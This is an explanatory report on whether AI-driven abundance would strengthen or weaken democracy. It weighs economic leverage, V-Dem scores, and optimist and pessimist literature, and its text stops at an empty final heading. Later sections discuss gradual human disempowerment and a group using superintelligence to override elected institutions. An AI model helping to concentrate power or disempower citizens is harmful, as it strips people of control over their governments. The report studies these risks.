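# Would AI-driven abundance strengthen or weaken democracy in the long run?

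## What abundance and democracy mean here

Modern governments rely on their citizens to do the work that produces the country's income, pay tax on what they earn, and serve in the army in wartime. Citizens rely on their governments for law, defence, schools and pensions. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots came to do most of the work, governments would need their citizens much less, while citizens might need their governments more. This report asks how that change would affect democracy.

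In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) define democracy as a system in which "the people, rather than monarchs or oligarchs, hold political power", mainly by voting for representatives. They think AI might raise confidence in democratic government by creating wealth and improving health and education, but that it might also concentrate the new wealth in a few companies and give political leaders more control than any earlier bureaucracy could.

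This debate is about whether people would be well provided for and whether they would keep the power to choose and remove their rulers. People often answer one of these questions and believe they have answered both.

### Abundance, and what stays scarce

Abundance means that most goods and services are very cheap to produce because machines do the work. Much of the price of a chair today pays the wages of carpenters, foresters, lorry drivers and shop assistants. Without those wages, the price could be low, but it would never reach zero because it would still include the cost of wood, energy and land, plus whatever the owners of the machines can charge.

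Some things would stay scarce however good the machines became. Machines can't make more land in central Paris. They also run on energy and raw materials, so an economy with vastly more machines might bid up the price of electricity even as chairs became almost worthless. Status is scarce because only one house can be the finest in the street. Political office is also scarce, because a country has one government at a time. People would therefore still have plenty to quarrel about, and they would still need politics to decide who gets the land and the power stations.

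People might also choose to keep some work for themselves. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Dorrell reports the economist Daniel Susskind's view that we may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel a moral duty to keep a person involved in medicine and politics. Susskind accepts that these limits could shift as AI improves.

The argument depends heavily on how far machines replace people. Under partial automation, machines replace most workers, but production still needs some highly skilled people, so a ruler has to keep at least that small group willing to work. Under full automation, machines can do all production at lower cost than people. People could still work, as some grow their own vegetables now, but production would not depend on them. In economists' models, wages may keep rising while automation is incomplete and may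 collapse once it is complete.

No economy is close to either condition in late 2026. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November because people left the labour force, while employers shed a net 6,000 jobs (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The pressure on jobs falls mainly on marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In August, 16% of US employees used AI daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year, but in May only 14% of those whose employers had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there (Gallup, *Artificial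 Intelligence*). AI capability is growing much faster than its effect on employment. The length of software tasks that leading models can finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the share of work on which the best system at least matched a paid professional rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a very high score would not mean whole professions had gone, because the projects are well defined and self-contained.

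### Labour share, rents and leverage

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor", because a firm can own it like a machine and have it do tasks that the firm once hired people to do. Money that used to go to wages can then go to the firm's owners.

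A falling labour share need not make workers poorer. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then raise the total to 1,000 while the labour share drops from 60% to 10%. Workers now receive 100, up from 60, although owners receive the other 90% of income. If the labour share dropped to 3%, workers would receive 30, half their old income in a country ten times as rich. Whether people live well would then depend on what they own and what the government gives them.

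Some of what owners receive is rents, meaning income from owning a scarce asset, such as an oil field, rather than from work. Abundance would not abolish rents, but it might change who collects them. If many firms could run equally good machines, competition would push down the firms' prices, and the rents would go to whoever owned what rivals could not copy, such as building land or electricity supply. If one firm had a much better AI system than its rivals, it might keep the rents. Rents matter for politics because a government can live on them, as some oil states do, and tax its citizens very little.

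Most of the pessimistic case rests on leverage, the ability of citizens to put pressure on rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience. Recent strikes show how this works on a smaller scale, against employers. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. Dorrell reports that US dockworkers who struck in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups could bargain because the studios and ports could not run for long without them. A dockworkers' strike would cost the owner nothing at a port where the cranes could run without them.

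Taxes work in a similar way. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK, so both governments have a strong reason to keep people in jobs and willing to pay. A government that switched to taxing the owners of machines might raise just as much money, but it would have far fewer taxpayers to worry about.

The labour share alone doesn't show how much leverage people have. Under partial automation, a few thousand engineers might earn a tiny part of national income and still be able to bring the country to a halt. Automating production also doesn't remove every kind of leverage at once. A ruler with fully automated factories may still need soldiers and police officers who will obey an order to fire on a crowd, at least until machines do that job too.

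The list of ways to withhold things leaves out voting because a vote is a legal right. It removes a government only if the people who lose the election actually leave office. Leverage can make it harder for them to stay, and courts, habit and the loyalty of officials also help. Much of the disagreement is about how much each of these matters.

### Measuring democracy

Many political scientists compare countries using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its polyarchy index, also called the Electoral Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a country has fair elections, wide suffrage, and freedom of speech and association. The word "polyarchy" comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who used it for the institutions that make real electoral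 competition possible.

V-Dem separately scores a "liberal component", which covers checks on the executive by courts and the legislature, the rule of law and respect for civil liberties. Free speech is a civil liberty but belongs to the polyarchy index, because an election means little when the opposition cannot speak. The two scores can still differ widely, as the 2025 figures in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) show.

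| Country | Polyarchy index | Liberal component |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mexico | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Qatar | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Mexico and Singapore score about the same on the polyarchy index, given its margin of error, but Singapore's liberal score is more than twice Mexico's. A resident of Singapore can expect much more from the courts than a resident of Mexico, but has no better chance of voting the government out.

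People can live comfortably without having political power, as citizens do in Qatar. It is among the richest countries in the world per person, and the state pays for its citizens' schooling and health care. But it ranks 178th of 179 on the polyarchy index, just above Saudi Arabia, and its citizens cannot remove their rulers. Describing an AI-rich future only by what people could consume therefore leaves open whether its politics would resemble Denmark's or Qatar's.

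The scores rest on the judgement of experts, who can all be too optimistic or pessimistic at the same time. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions about global decline overstated. The cut-offs between categories such as "electoral democracy" and "electoral autocracy" are also arbitrary, as they point out, which makes the underlying scores a safer guide than the labels.

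### Three outcomes that people run together

"Good for democracy" can mean that autocracies become democratic, that existing democracies survive, or that existing democracies work well. We often can't learn much about one of these from evidence about another.

A democracy's survival is distinct from its quality. Democratic breakdown is the replacement of a democracy by a dictatorship, for example through a coup, as when soldiers removed Burkina Faso's elected government. Backsliding is a gradual loss of fair elections, free speech or checks on rulers within a country that still holds elections. The United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on V-Dem's polyarchy index in 2025, and V-Dem's investigators attribute the drop mainly to declining media freedom, since the quality of elections and the right to vote had not changed. A study that counted only breakdowns would miss this decline. Abundance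 might likewise make coups very rare and still leave democracies working worse.

Abundance could also help democracies survive while making dictatorships less likely to democratise. Comfortable people have a lot to lose from upheaval, so they might be reluctant to back a coup against an elected government or to revolt against a dictator. In that case abundance would tend to preserve whatever system a country already had, and its long-run effect would depend heavily on how democratic the country was when abundance arrived.

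### Where the positions part

Some people argue that abundance would strengthen democracy, because richer, more secure and better-educated people demand a say in government and have less reason to follow a strongman. Others argue that it would weaken democracy, because rulers who no longer need citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers lose their main reason to answer to them. A third group holds that the result depends much less on abundance itself than on who owns the machines and how strong a country's institutions are when human work loses its value.

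Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the past. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, but nearly all of them became rich through the work of their own people. If wealth itself protects democracy, wealth from machines should too, but if the protection came from rulers' need for workers, history is a much weaker guide to a future without that need. Oil states are the closest existing case of income that needs few workers, so it matters whether oil made them less democratic and whether AI income would resemble oil income. The history of the vote also matters, because if rulers extended it mainly to get soldiers and keep workers quiet, they might have little reason to defend it once they no longer need soldiers or workers.

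The remaining disputes are about the future. Competition might spread ownership of automated production widely or leave it with a handful of firms, and it is unclear how easily a handful of owners could turn wealth into political rule. It is also unclear what could replace the leverage citizens lose. A monthly government payment would keep people fed, but a government that can stop the payment may gain more power over its citizens than they have over it. Voting shares in the machines might give citizens more leverage, if nobody could later take the shares away.

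## The case that abundance would strengthen democracy

Optimists give four main reasons to think abundance would be good for democracy. Prosperous people may demand more freedom, and growth may make them less hostile to one another. People who don't need a job may find it easier to speak out and organise. Cheap expert advice from AI may also help citizens check what officials are doing. These arguments rest on different premises, so the others could still hold if one turned out to be wrong.

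### Prosperity and the demand for freedom

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the classic argument that prosperity supports democracy in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He found that in Europe and the English-speaking world, stable democracies were on average richer, more industrialised, more urban and better educated than dictatorships and unstable democracies. Lipset thought secure incomes made workers more willing to wait for gradual reform, and so less drawn to revolutionary parties. He also thought that a large middle class rewards moderate parties, and that the rich in a wealthy country are readier to hand over power because they can lose an election without losing everything. He believed schooling taught people to tolerate opponents and distrust extremists, but noted that Germany's democracy had failed even though the country was among the best educated in Europe.

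While Lipset was mostly explaining why democracies last, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel tried to explain why people come to want democracy in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs and priorities. They argue that people who grow up worried about food or violence tend to put order and survival first, and will often accept a strongman who promises both. People who grow up secure take survival for granted and care more about choosing how to live, an outlook that Inglehart and Welzel call "self-expression values". Once enough people hold these values, they press for the rights to act on them, and rulers find it hard to refuse.

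Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that these gains should promote democracy because people want more self-expression once their other needs are met. He puts particular weight on mental health, well-being and education, since people who have more of them are less likely to support authoritarian leaders. He claims only that better living standards have promoted democracy "to at least some extent" in the past.

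Other optimists appeal to the Industrial Revolution. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations that AI could bring either a new Renaissance or the "upheaval and disarray" of a new Industrial Revolution. Koopman (2026), who heads the pro-technology Abundance Institute, replied in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* that the Industrial Revolution is the better model. He points out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food during the Renaissance, in 1600, than it had in 1475. About one English child in three died before the age of five around 1800, compared with about one in 200 today. He credits the Industrial Revolution with having "shifted power to the masses", and he wants AI to spread in the same way, through ordinary people using it. He fears that the kind of regulation Altman and other AI executives have called for would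 leave power with existing companies and officials.

The most direct objection is that past prosperity depended on ordinary people's work. Factories and offices needed people who could read, count and keep to a timetable, so governments and employers had a reason to educate them. Workers also met every day, which made it easier to form unions and parties. Inglehart and Welzel themselves argue that people who use their own judgement in skilled jobs get used to making decisions and come to expect a say in politics too. Full automation would keep the prosperity but remove the economic need for the schooling and the jobs, which may also have helped produce the demand for freedom.

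This objection doesn't show that the demand would disappear. Parents might want their children to be educated even if no employer did, and AI tutors could make a good education very cheap. But researchers disagree about how much national income mattered even when people earned it by working, and rulers in some rich or fast-growing countries have not given way. Amodei himself gives the example of China, which US policymakers once wrongly believed free trade would liberalise as it grew richer.

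Timing is another difficulty. Inglehart and Welzel think people form their basic values when they are young and mostly keep them, so a society changes as younger generations replace older ones. If abundance arrived within ten years, the first children to grow up with it would reach voting age a decade or more later, which would give a dictator time to prepare for them.

### Growth and the fight over shares

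The economist Benjamin Friedman makes a different argument in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), based much more on whether people are getting richer than on how rich they already are. People judge their living standards partly against their own past and partly against what others have. If incomes stagnate, they can get ahead only by overtaking someone else. Rising incomes let most people feel better off than they used to be, so they mind less about how they compare with others and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and let minorities advance.

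Friedman supports this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He concedes that the Great Depression fits badly in the American case, since it led to the New Deal and more generous politics, while in Germany it helped bring Hitler to power. His theory also implies that a rich country can become intolerant if it stops growing, so wealth alone would not secure a democracy permanently.

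Altman (2021) takes a similar view in *Moore's Law for Everything*. He writes that without growth, democracy can turn antagonistic "as people seek to vote money away from each other", and that distrust and polarisation follow. Fast growth, he argues, gives people less to fight about. He imagines the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, groceries that now cost £100 would cost about 10p after twenty years.

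Friedman's argument depends on growth reaching most people. In the earlier example, a country's income rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 3%, so workers' income drops from 60 to 30. Unless they own assets or receive payments, they are worse off than before and far worse off than the owners, so Friedman's theory would predict resentment even during a boom. Preventing that resentment would be cheap. The owners' income has risen from 40 to 970, and giving workers back the 30 they lost would cost about 3% of that gain. Optimists can fairly say that no earlier society could have compensated its losers so easily, though the owners would still need a reason to do it.

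Growth also can't create more land, status or political office, and competition for them might become fiercer as people have more money to spend on it.

How people receive their income may also matter. Elections today change most people's income only a little, because most of it comes from an employer or a business. If it came mainly from a government payment, every election would be about everybody's income. Altman seems to expect this. He proposes paying all adults from a tax on companies and land, and he wants a constitutional amendment limiting the tax to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". The amendment suggests he isn't sure that growth would end fights over who gets how much.

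### Free time and independence

Someone who works for the biggest employer in town and wants to criticise it, or stand for the council against one of its managers, has to consider how they would pay the rent if they were fired. Someone working two jobs may never have time to attend a meeting. If abundance removed both problems, many more people could take part in politics.

The idea that political participation depends on material security is much older than AI. Ancient Athens paid its citizens to sit on juries, and later to attend the assembly, so that people who lived by their labour could afford to come. In eighteenth-century Britain, defenders of property qualifications for voting argued for excluding the poor on the grounds that a man who depended on a landlord or master would vote as he was told. By the same reasoning, abundance might strengthen democracy, because it could give everyone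 the independence that once belonged to property owners.

Altman thinks AI will free people to spend more time with their families, enjoy art and nature, or "work toward social good", and that a share in the country's wealth would give them the "freedoms, powers, autonomies, and opportunities" of economic self-determination. He also expects AI to let many more people work for themselves. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that Altman predicted the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen in an August 2026 interview, though Altman conceded that it would come later than he had once thought.

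People would not necessarily spend their free time on politics. *Voice and Equality* (1995), a large study of political participation in the United States by Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, found that free time helped people take part, but so did skills such as running a meeting or writing a persuasive letter, which many people had learned at work. In a society without jobs, people would have more free time but lose one of the places where they learn these skills.

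The best-known study of people who suddenly had nothing but time is discouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers borrowed far fewer library books than before, and their clubs and political organisations lost members. But they were also poor and had lost their jobs against their will, so people with a comfortable income might behave differently. Pensioners have both time and an income, and in most democracies they vote more than the young. However, they formed their political habits over decades of work, and nobody has observed a whole society that never had to work.

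The claim about independence looks weaker than the claim about time. People who live on a single government payment can't switch to another source of income the way a worker who falls out with an employer can look for another job, so abundance might replace dependence on many employers with dependence on one government. Whether it did would depend on how easily the government could cut off its critics. Workplaces have also given people somewhere to organise, and unions recruited most of their members there. People who don't need a job may be freer to complain, but they may have less influence if they never meet.

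### Cheap expertise for citizens

The last argument is that AI could help ordinary people catch up with governments, which have lawyers, statisticians and press officers that most citizens lack. If AI made that kind of help almost free, this could happen without abundance, even in a country where everyone still had to work.

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes how a voter's AI agent could check a politician's claim against the evidence and against what the politician said last year. Politicians who expected such checks would have less reason to make dubious claims. Page also cites *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to examine the expenses of members of parliament. Its software, Rosie, identifies and publishes suspicious expense claims, which would take people a huge amount of time to do by hand.

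Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants as evidence that AI makes citizens better informed. People who used AI models to research political questions became more accurate and got better at telling true information from false, but an ordinary internet search produced about the same gains. This should ease fears that chatbots would mostly mislead people. But voters have had search engines for decades, so any large benefit would have to come from people checking much more often because it had become so easy.

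Besides fact-checking, Amodei hopes for an AI that gets people everything the government legally owes them and helps them follow its confusing rules. He thinks this would make people less cynical about the state, because much of their cynicism comes from bad public services. AI might also watch for violations of basic rights and help courts reach more impartial decisions. He suggests it could give every dissident in a dictatorship a brilliant adviser on how to organise resistance, if the government couldn't block it. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and is much less confident in them than in his predictions about medicine.

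Researchers have tested one part of this vision, the hope that AI could help citizens reach agreement. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a political question, are expensive, hard to run on a large scale and often dominated by a few voices. To get around these problems, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafts statements that the group might jointly endorse, predicts how each member would rate them, and puts forward those it expects the group to rate most highly. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues improved the system over several rounds by training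 it on people's ratings.

Tessler and colleagues ran the experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the process. The best statements included points from the minority while respecting the majority's position. The results held up in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

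These are good results for a first test, but 56% is a fairly narrow win, and the human mediators were other participants with a cash incentive, who may have been much worse at mediating than professionals. Since then, researchers have debated what the results mean more than they have added to them. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that there is little empirical work on whether language models help people deliberate. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiment, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. People in an assembly learn to live with opponents partly by having to listen to them, and they might not have to listen if a machine writes the compromise for them.

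Making participation easier could also damage it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), political scientist David Altman looks at initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to force a public vote on a law. He has found that initiatives can work as a safety valve when elected politicians ignore the public. AI can now help to draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different appeal for each of them. Until now, a campaign had to recruit volunteers and win over existing organisations, so reaching the ballot showed that real people supported the proposal. A well-funded group with good software might soon reach the ballot without those volunteers and organisations. Altman thinks AI could still improve deliberation if countries required watermarks on synthetic content, independent audits of algorithms and AI platforms that serve the public interest.

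Officials can also use AI to watch the citizens who are watching them, as Page stresses in the more pessimistic half of his essay. His hopeful scenario requires AI agents that serve their users, and AI companies with too little central influence to slant what those agents tell people. Even if a perfectly loyal agent told a voter that a minister had lied, somebody would still need the power to remove the minister. Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, warns that people could be losing that power even while they continue to vote.

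### What Altman and Amodei now doubt

Both executives attached conditions to their optimism from the start, and both have since become more worried about who will hold power. In 2021 Altman expected power to move from labour to capital, and he wrote that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He later wrote in *Three Observations* that the balance between labour and capital "could easily get messed up". By March 2026 he was saying that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it (Fortune, 2026).

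Altman's recent statements are more directly about politics. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes one future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which power is decentralised and held by people. He says OpenAI is working for the second by giving as many people as possible access to AI. In August he added that fear of AI could lead people to trade too much liberty for safety and leave control with a few. But access is a weaker guarantee than he suggests. Someone who uses an AI system through a company's website has a useful tool, but the company can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. As Wheatley notes, OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed.

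Even in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would advance democracy as it would advance health, and he worried that it would improve propaganda and surveillance. His hopes for democracy depended on democratic countries acquiring the most powerful AI first and using it to keep information flowing freely across borders.

Amodei expresses deeper doubts in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working", and he worries that this has already begun. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that better living standards should promote democracy, because the AI that raised those standards could also make people unnecessary to the economy.

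## The case that abundance would weaken democracy

Amodei had already made this point in a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He added that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". He suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. Such a tax could replace some lost wages, but it wouldn't restore the leverage people have when they can go on strike.

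Researchers had been working on the same idea for several years. Their versions differ, but most of them share an argument with four steps:

1. Rulers grant and respect ordinary people's rights mainly because they need those people to work, pay tax and fight. (Empirical: a claim about history.)
2. Full automation would remove that need, including in the army and the police. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
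3. Citizens' rights would then rest on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, or on laws and elections that nobody could make them obey. (Theoretical: it follows from what leverage is.)
4. Goodwill and unenforceable rules eventually fail. (Theoretical: a prediction about how powerful people behave, with no direct precedent.)

Historically, being needed has not always brought people rights. American planters depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people but gave them no rights. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work, and a ruler who needs their work can use force to stop them from refusing.

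The argument also depends heavily on the claim that people's leverage is mainly what protects their rights. If habit, religion and national pride provided half of that protection, losing leverage would weaken democracy without ending it. Under partial automation, the few people still needed for production might use their leverage only for themselves.

### Why democracy spread, and why it might recede

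In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel uses history to question whether democracy will last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Social trends that have lasted only a couple of centuries often reverse. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for about two hundred years and then lost it. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel accepts that other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

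Being rare in history is weak evidence by itself that something won't last. Writing is about as old as the state, and most of the world's adults couldn't read until the twentieth century, but few people would call mass literacy a fad. Whether the causes of a trend are still present matters much more than how rare it has been.

Garfinkel's explanation draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. Factories were harder to redistribute than land, because peasants can farm a divided estate but workers can't run a divided car factory. Factory owners could also threaten to build elsewhere, and they gained from the public schools that voters wanted. Meanwhile, cities made it easier for crowds to gather, and mass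 armies gave commoners weapons.

Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse this. Strikes and draft resistance would be pointless, and machines could break up protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because most people might live on welfare and could vote for far larger payments without harming production. He describes the present as a "valley" between industrialisation and automation where democracy happens to grow well. He thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not, though he is talking about centuries and doesn't put much trust in any single theory of why democracy spread.

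*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviewed a wider range of research on why democracy arose and lasted, and examined what automation would do to each cause.

| Cause | How it helped democracy | Expected effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that reduced inequality | Elites had less to fear from redistribution | Growth continues, but inequality probably rises |
| Mass armies | Rulers offered the vote in return for military service | Drones reduce the need for soldiers |
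| Educated workers | Employers gained from schooling, and workers gained bargaining power | Production needs fewer skilled people |
| Innovation | Democracies may invent more, though studies disagree | The advantage fades if AI does the research |
| Success in war | Democracies had motivated soldiers and better weapons, and chose their wars carefully | Motivation and the lead in weapons matter less |
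| Use of information | Central planners couldn't process enough of it | AI lets autocrats process it centrally |

Von Knebel thinks democracy's advantage in using information is the one most likely to disappear. He also expects the most stable autocracies to be those that keep their citizens comfortable, as the Gulf monarchies do.

Unlike Garfinkel, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites accepted democracy, because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO aircraft to help bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how dangerous a revolt would be, since a general strike or a mutiny can topple a government whose citizens own no guns. If von Knebel is right, automated policing would threaten democracy less than the loss of people's value as soldiers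 and workers would.

Von Knebel concentrated on causes that automation was likely to affect, so it is less surprising that automation threatens all six. The analysis largely left out causes that automation might leave mostly intact, such as having democratic neighbours or a long experience of political pluralism.

### What states and firms would stop paying for

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus more on money and the near future. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Governments build schools and honest courts because educated people who trust the law earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because a good engineer can leave for a competitor.

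An organisation that earned its income from AI would lose the financial reason to look after people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with rentier states that live on oil and neglect their people. They expect the curse to be stronger than its oil equivalent because AI keeps improving, can't run out, and could replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil monarchy has to employ. One sign of the curse taking hold, they suggest, would be rich countries beginning to rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, whereas in 2022 corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

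Drago and Laine think governments would have no reason to pay for schools, even though parents might always want human teachers, as is often argued. They expect most people to end up poor as well as powerless unless someone changes these incentives.

This argument is less convincing for democracies than for companies and dictatorships. Drago and Laine themselves say that governments also serve people who can vote them out. Automation doesn't abolish voting, so a minister who closed the schools to save money might lose the next election. The curse could impoverish people in a democracy only if elections first stopped constraining the government. They partly accept this, since they call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping the curse and point to Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil.

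### Losses that feed one another

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that elections could stop constraining governments without anyone abolishing them. They distinguish two ways people keep the economy, the state and culture working in their interest. One is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is unintended, and exists because every institution, from tax offices to police forces, needs people to run it. They think the second may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

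They expect each loss to cause others. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to lobby for laws that make further replacement easier. People who have lost their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Officials use AI to draft rules that citizens can't follow without an AI of their own. Companies and governments that refuse to automate fall behind those that do, so all this can happen even if nobody plans it and the AI systems do as they are told.

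Redistribution could make part of the problem worse, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, just as the state becomes less reliable.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but they decide less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture now reach more people but who remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people compete with machines for land and energy and can no longer afford necessities.

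The argument about culture is the hardest to assess. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in 2025, so many users had become attached to it that the company brought it back. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but he thinks similar attachments could lead people to campaign for AI systems to get resources and rights. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that as long as people have most of the money, AI systems will produce the culture that people want to buy. Duvenaud replies that spending by people could become tiny compared with trade among machines.

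*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped early enough, people would still do work that machines couldn't, and would keep some leverage. But AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so it seems more important to ask how strongly the losses would reinforce one another, which nobody has measured. One example Kulveit and colleagues give is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence politicians and the public. Yet democratic governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, and smoking among American adults fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to little more than 10% in the early 2020s.

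### Competition between states

Duvenaud argues that governments would also gain a reason to restrict liberty. He told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and he thinks citizens whose work was no longer needed would become a burden on the state.

He expects people without jobs to spend much of their time demanding larger government payments for their own group, often at another group's expense. Politics would become a constant, unstable fight. Governments that tolerated this fighting would fall behind those that suppressed it, so competition would push free countries to become less free even if their leaders didn't want that.

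Duvenaud sees this as a reversal of how ordinary people gained importance. Prussia began to educate commoners in the eighteenth century because it needed capable musket armies, even though its elites disliked the idea. Drago and Laine give a much older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a few chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later let states arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. Both examples suggest that military technology can affect who holds power, but neither shows that a modern democracy would lose to a dictatorship merely because it tolerated protests.

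The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's freedoms. He also pointed out a tension in Duvenaud's account, in which citizens are too weak to defend their rights but disruptive enough to bring down a government. Duvenaud answered that their disruptiveness would provoke the crackdown.

But people who can bring down a government have a lot of leverage. Duvenaud's account therefore works best for a period when people no longer contribute much but can still cause trouble. In 2022 Canadian lorry drivers blocked the streets of Ottawa for weeks to protest against a vaccine requirement. Duvenaud notes that people won't have big lorries for this in future, but then a government would also lose little by letting them protest. The disadvantage of allowing freedom might then be small compared with a country's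 advantages in chips, energy or allies. Duvenaud also accepts that governments might agree not to compete in this way.

### If one group controls superintelligence

Other pessimists expect power to shift much faster. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person or organisation, would end liberal democracy "by strong default". Whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition. If the head of a government ASI project refused an order from the president or Congress, nobody could enforce it. Dickens concludes that people would keep their liberties only if those controllers allowed it, even if a democracy built the system and it did exactly what its controllers wanted.

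This version barely depends on automating work. It could come true while most people still had jobs, because a strike might achieve nothing against someone with overwhelming force.

Dickens sketches one way to keep power balanced. Everyone would receive an AI assistant, and developers would then improve AI in steps so small that a new generation could never defeat all the existing assistants combined. Everyone would get each improvement before developers started on the next. A developer that withheld a new system would risk a conflict it couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working and would much prefer an international pause in AI development.

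His prediction depends on one group getting far ahead of everyone else. Several companies in the United States and China are now at or near the frontier, which makes a single winner less certain. Even overwhelming force doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States discovered in Afghanistan.

### Institutions that outlive their causes

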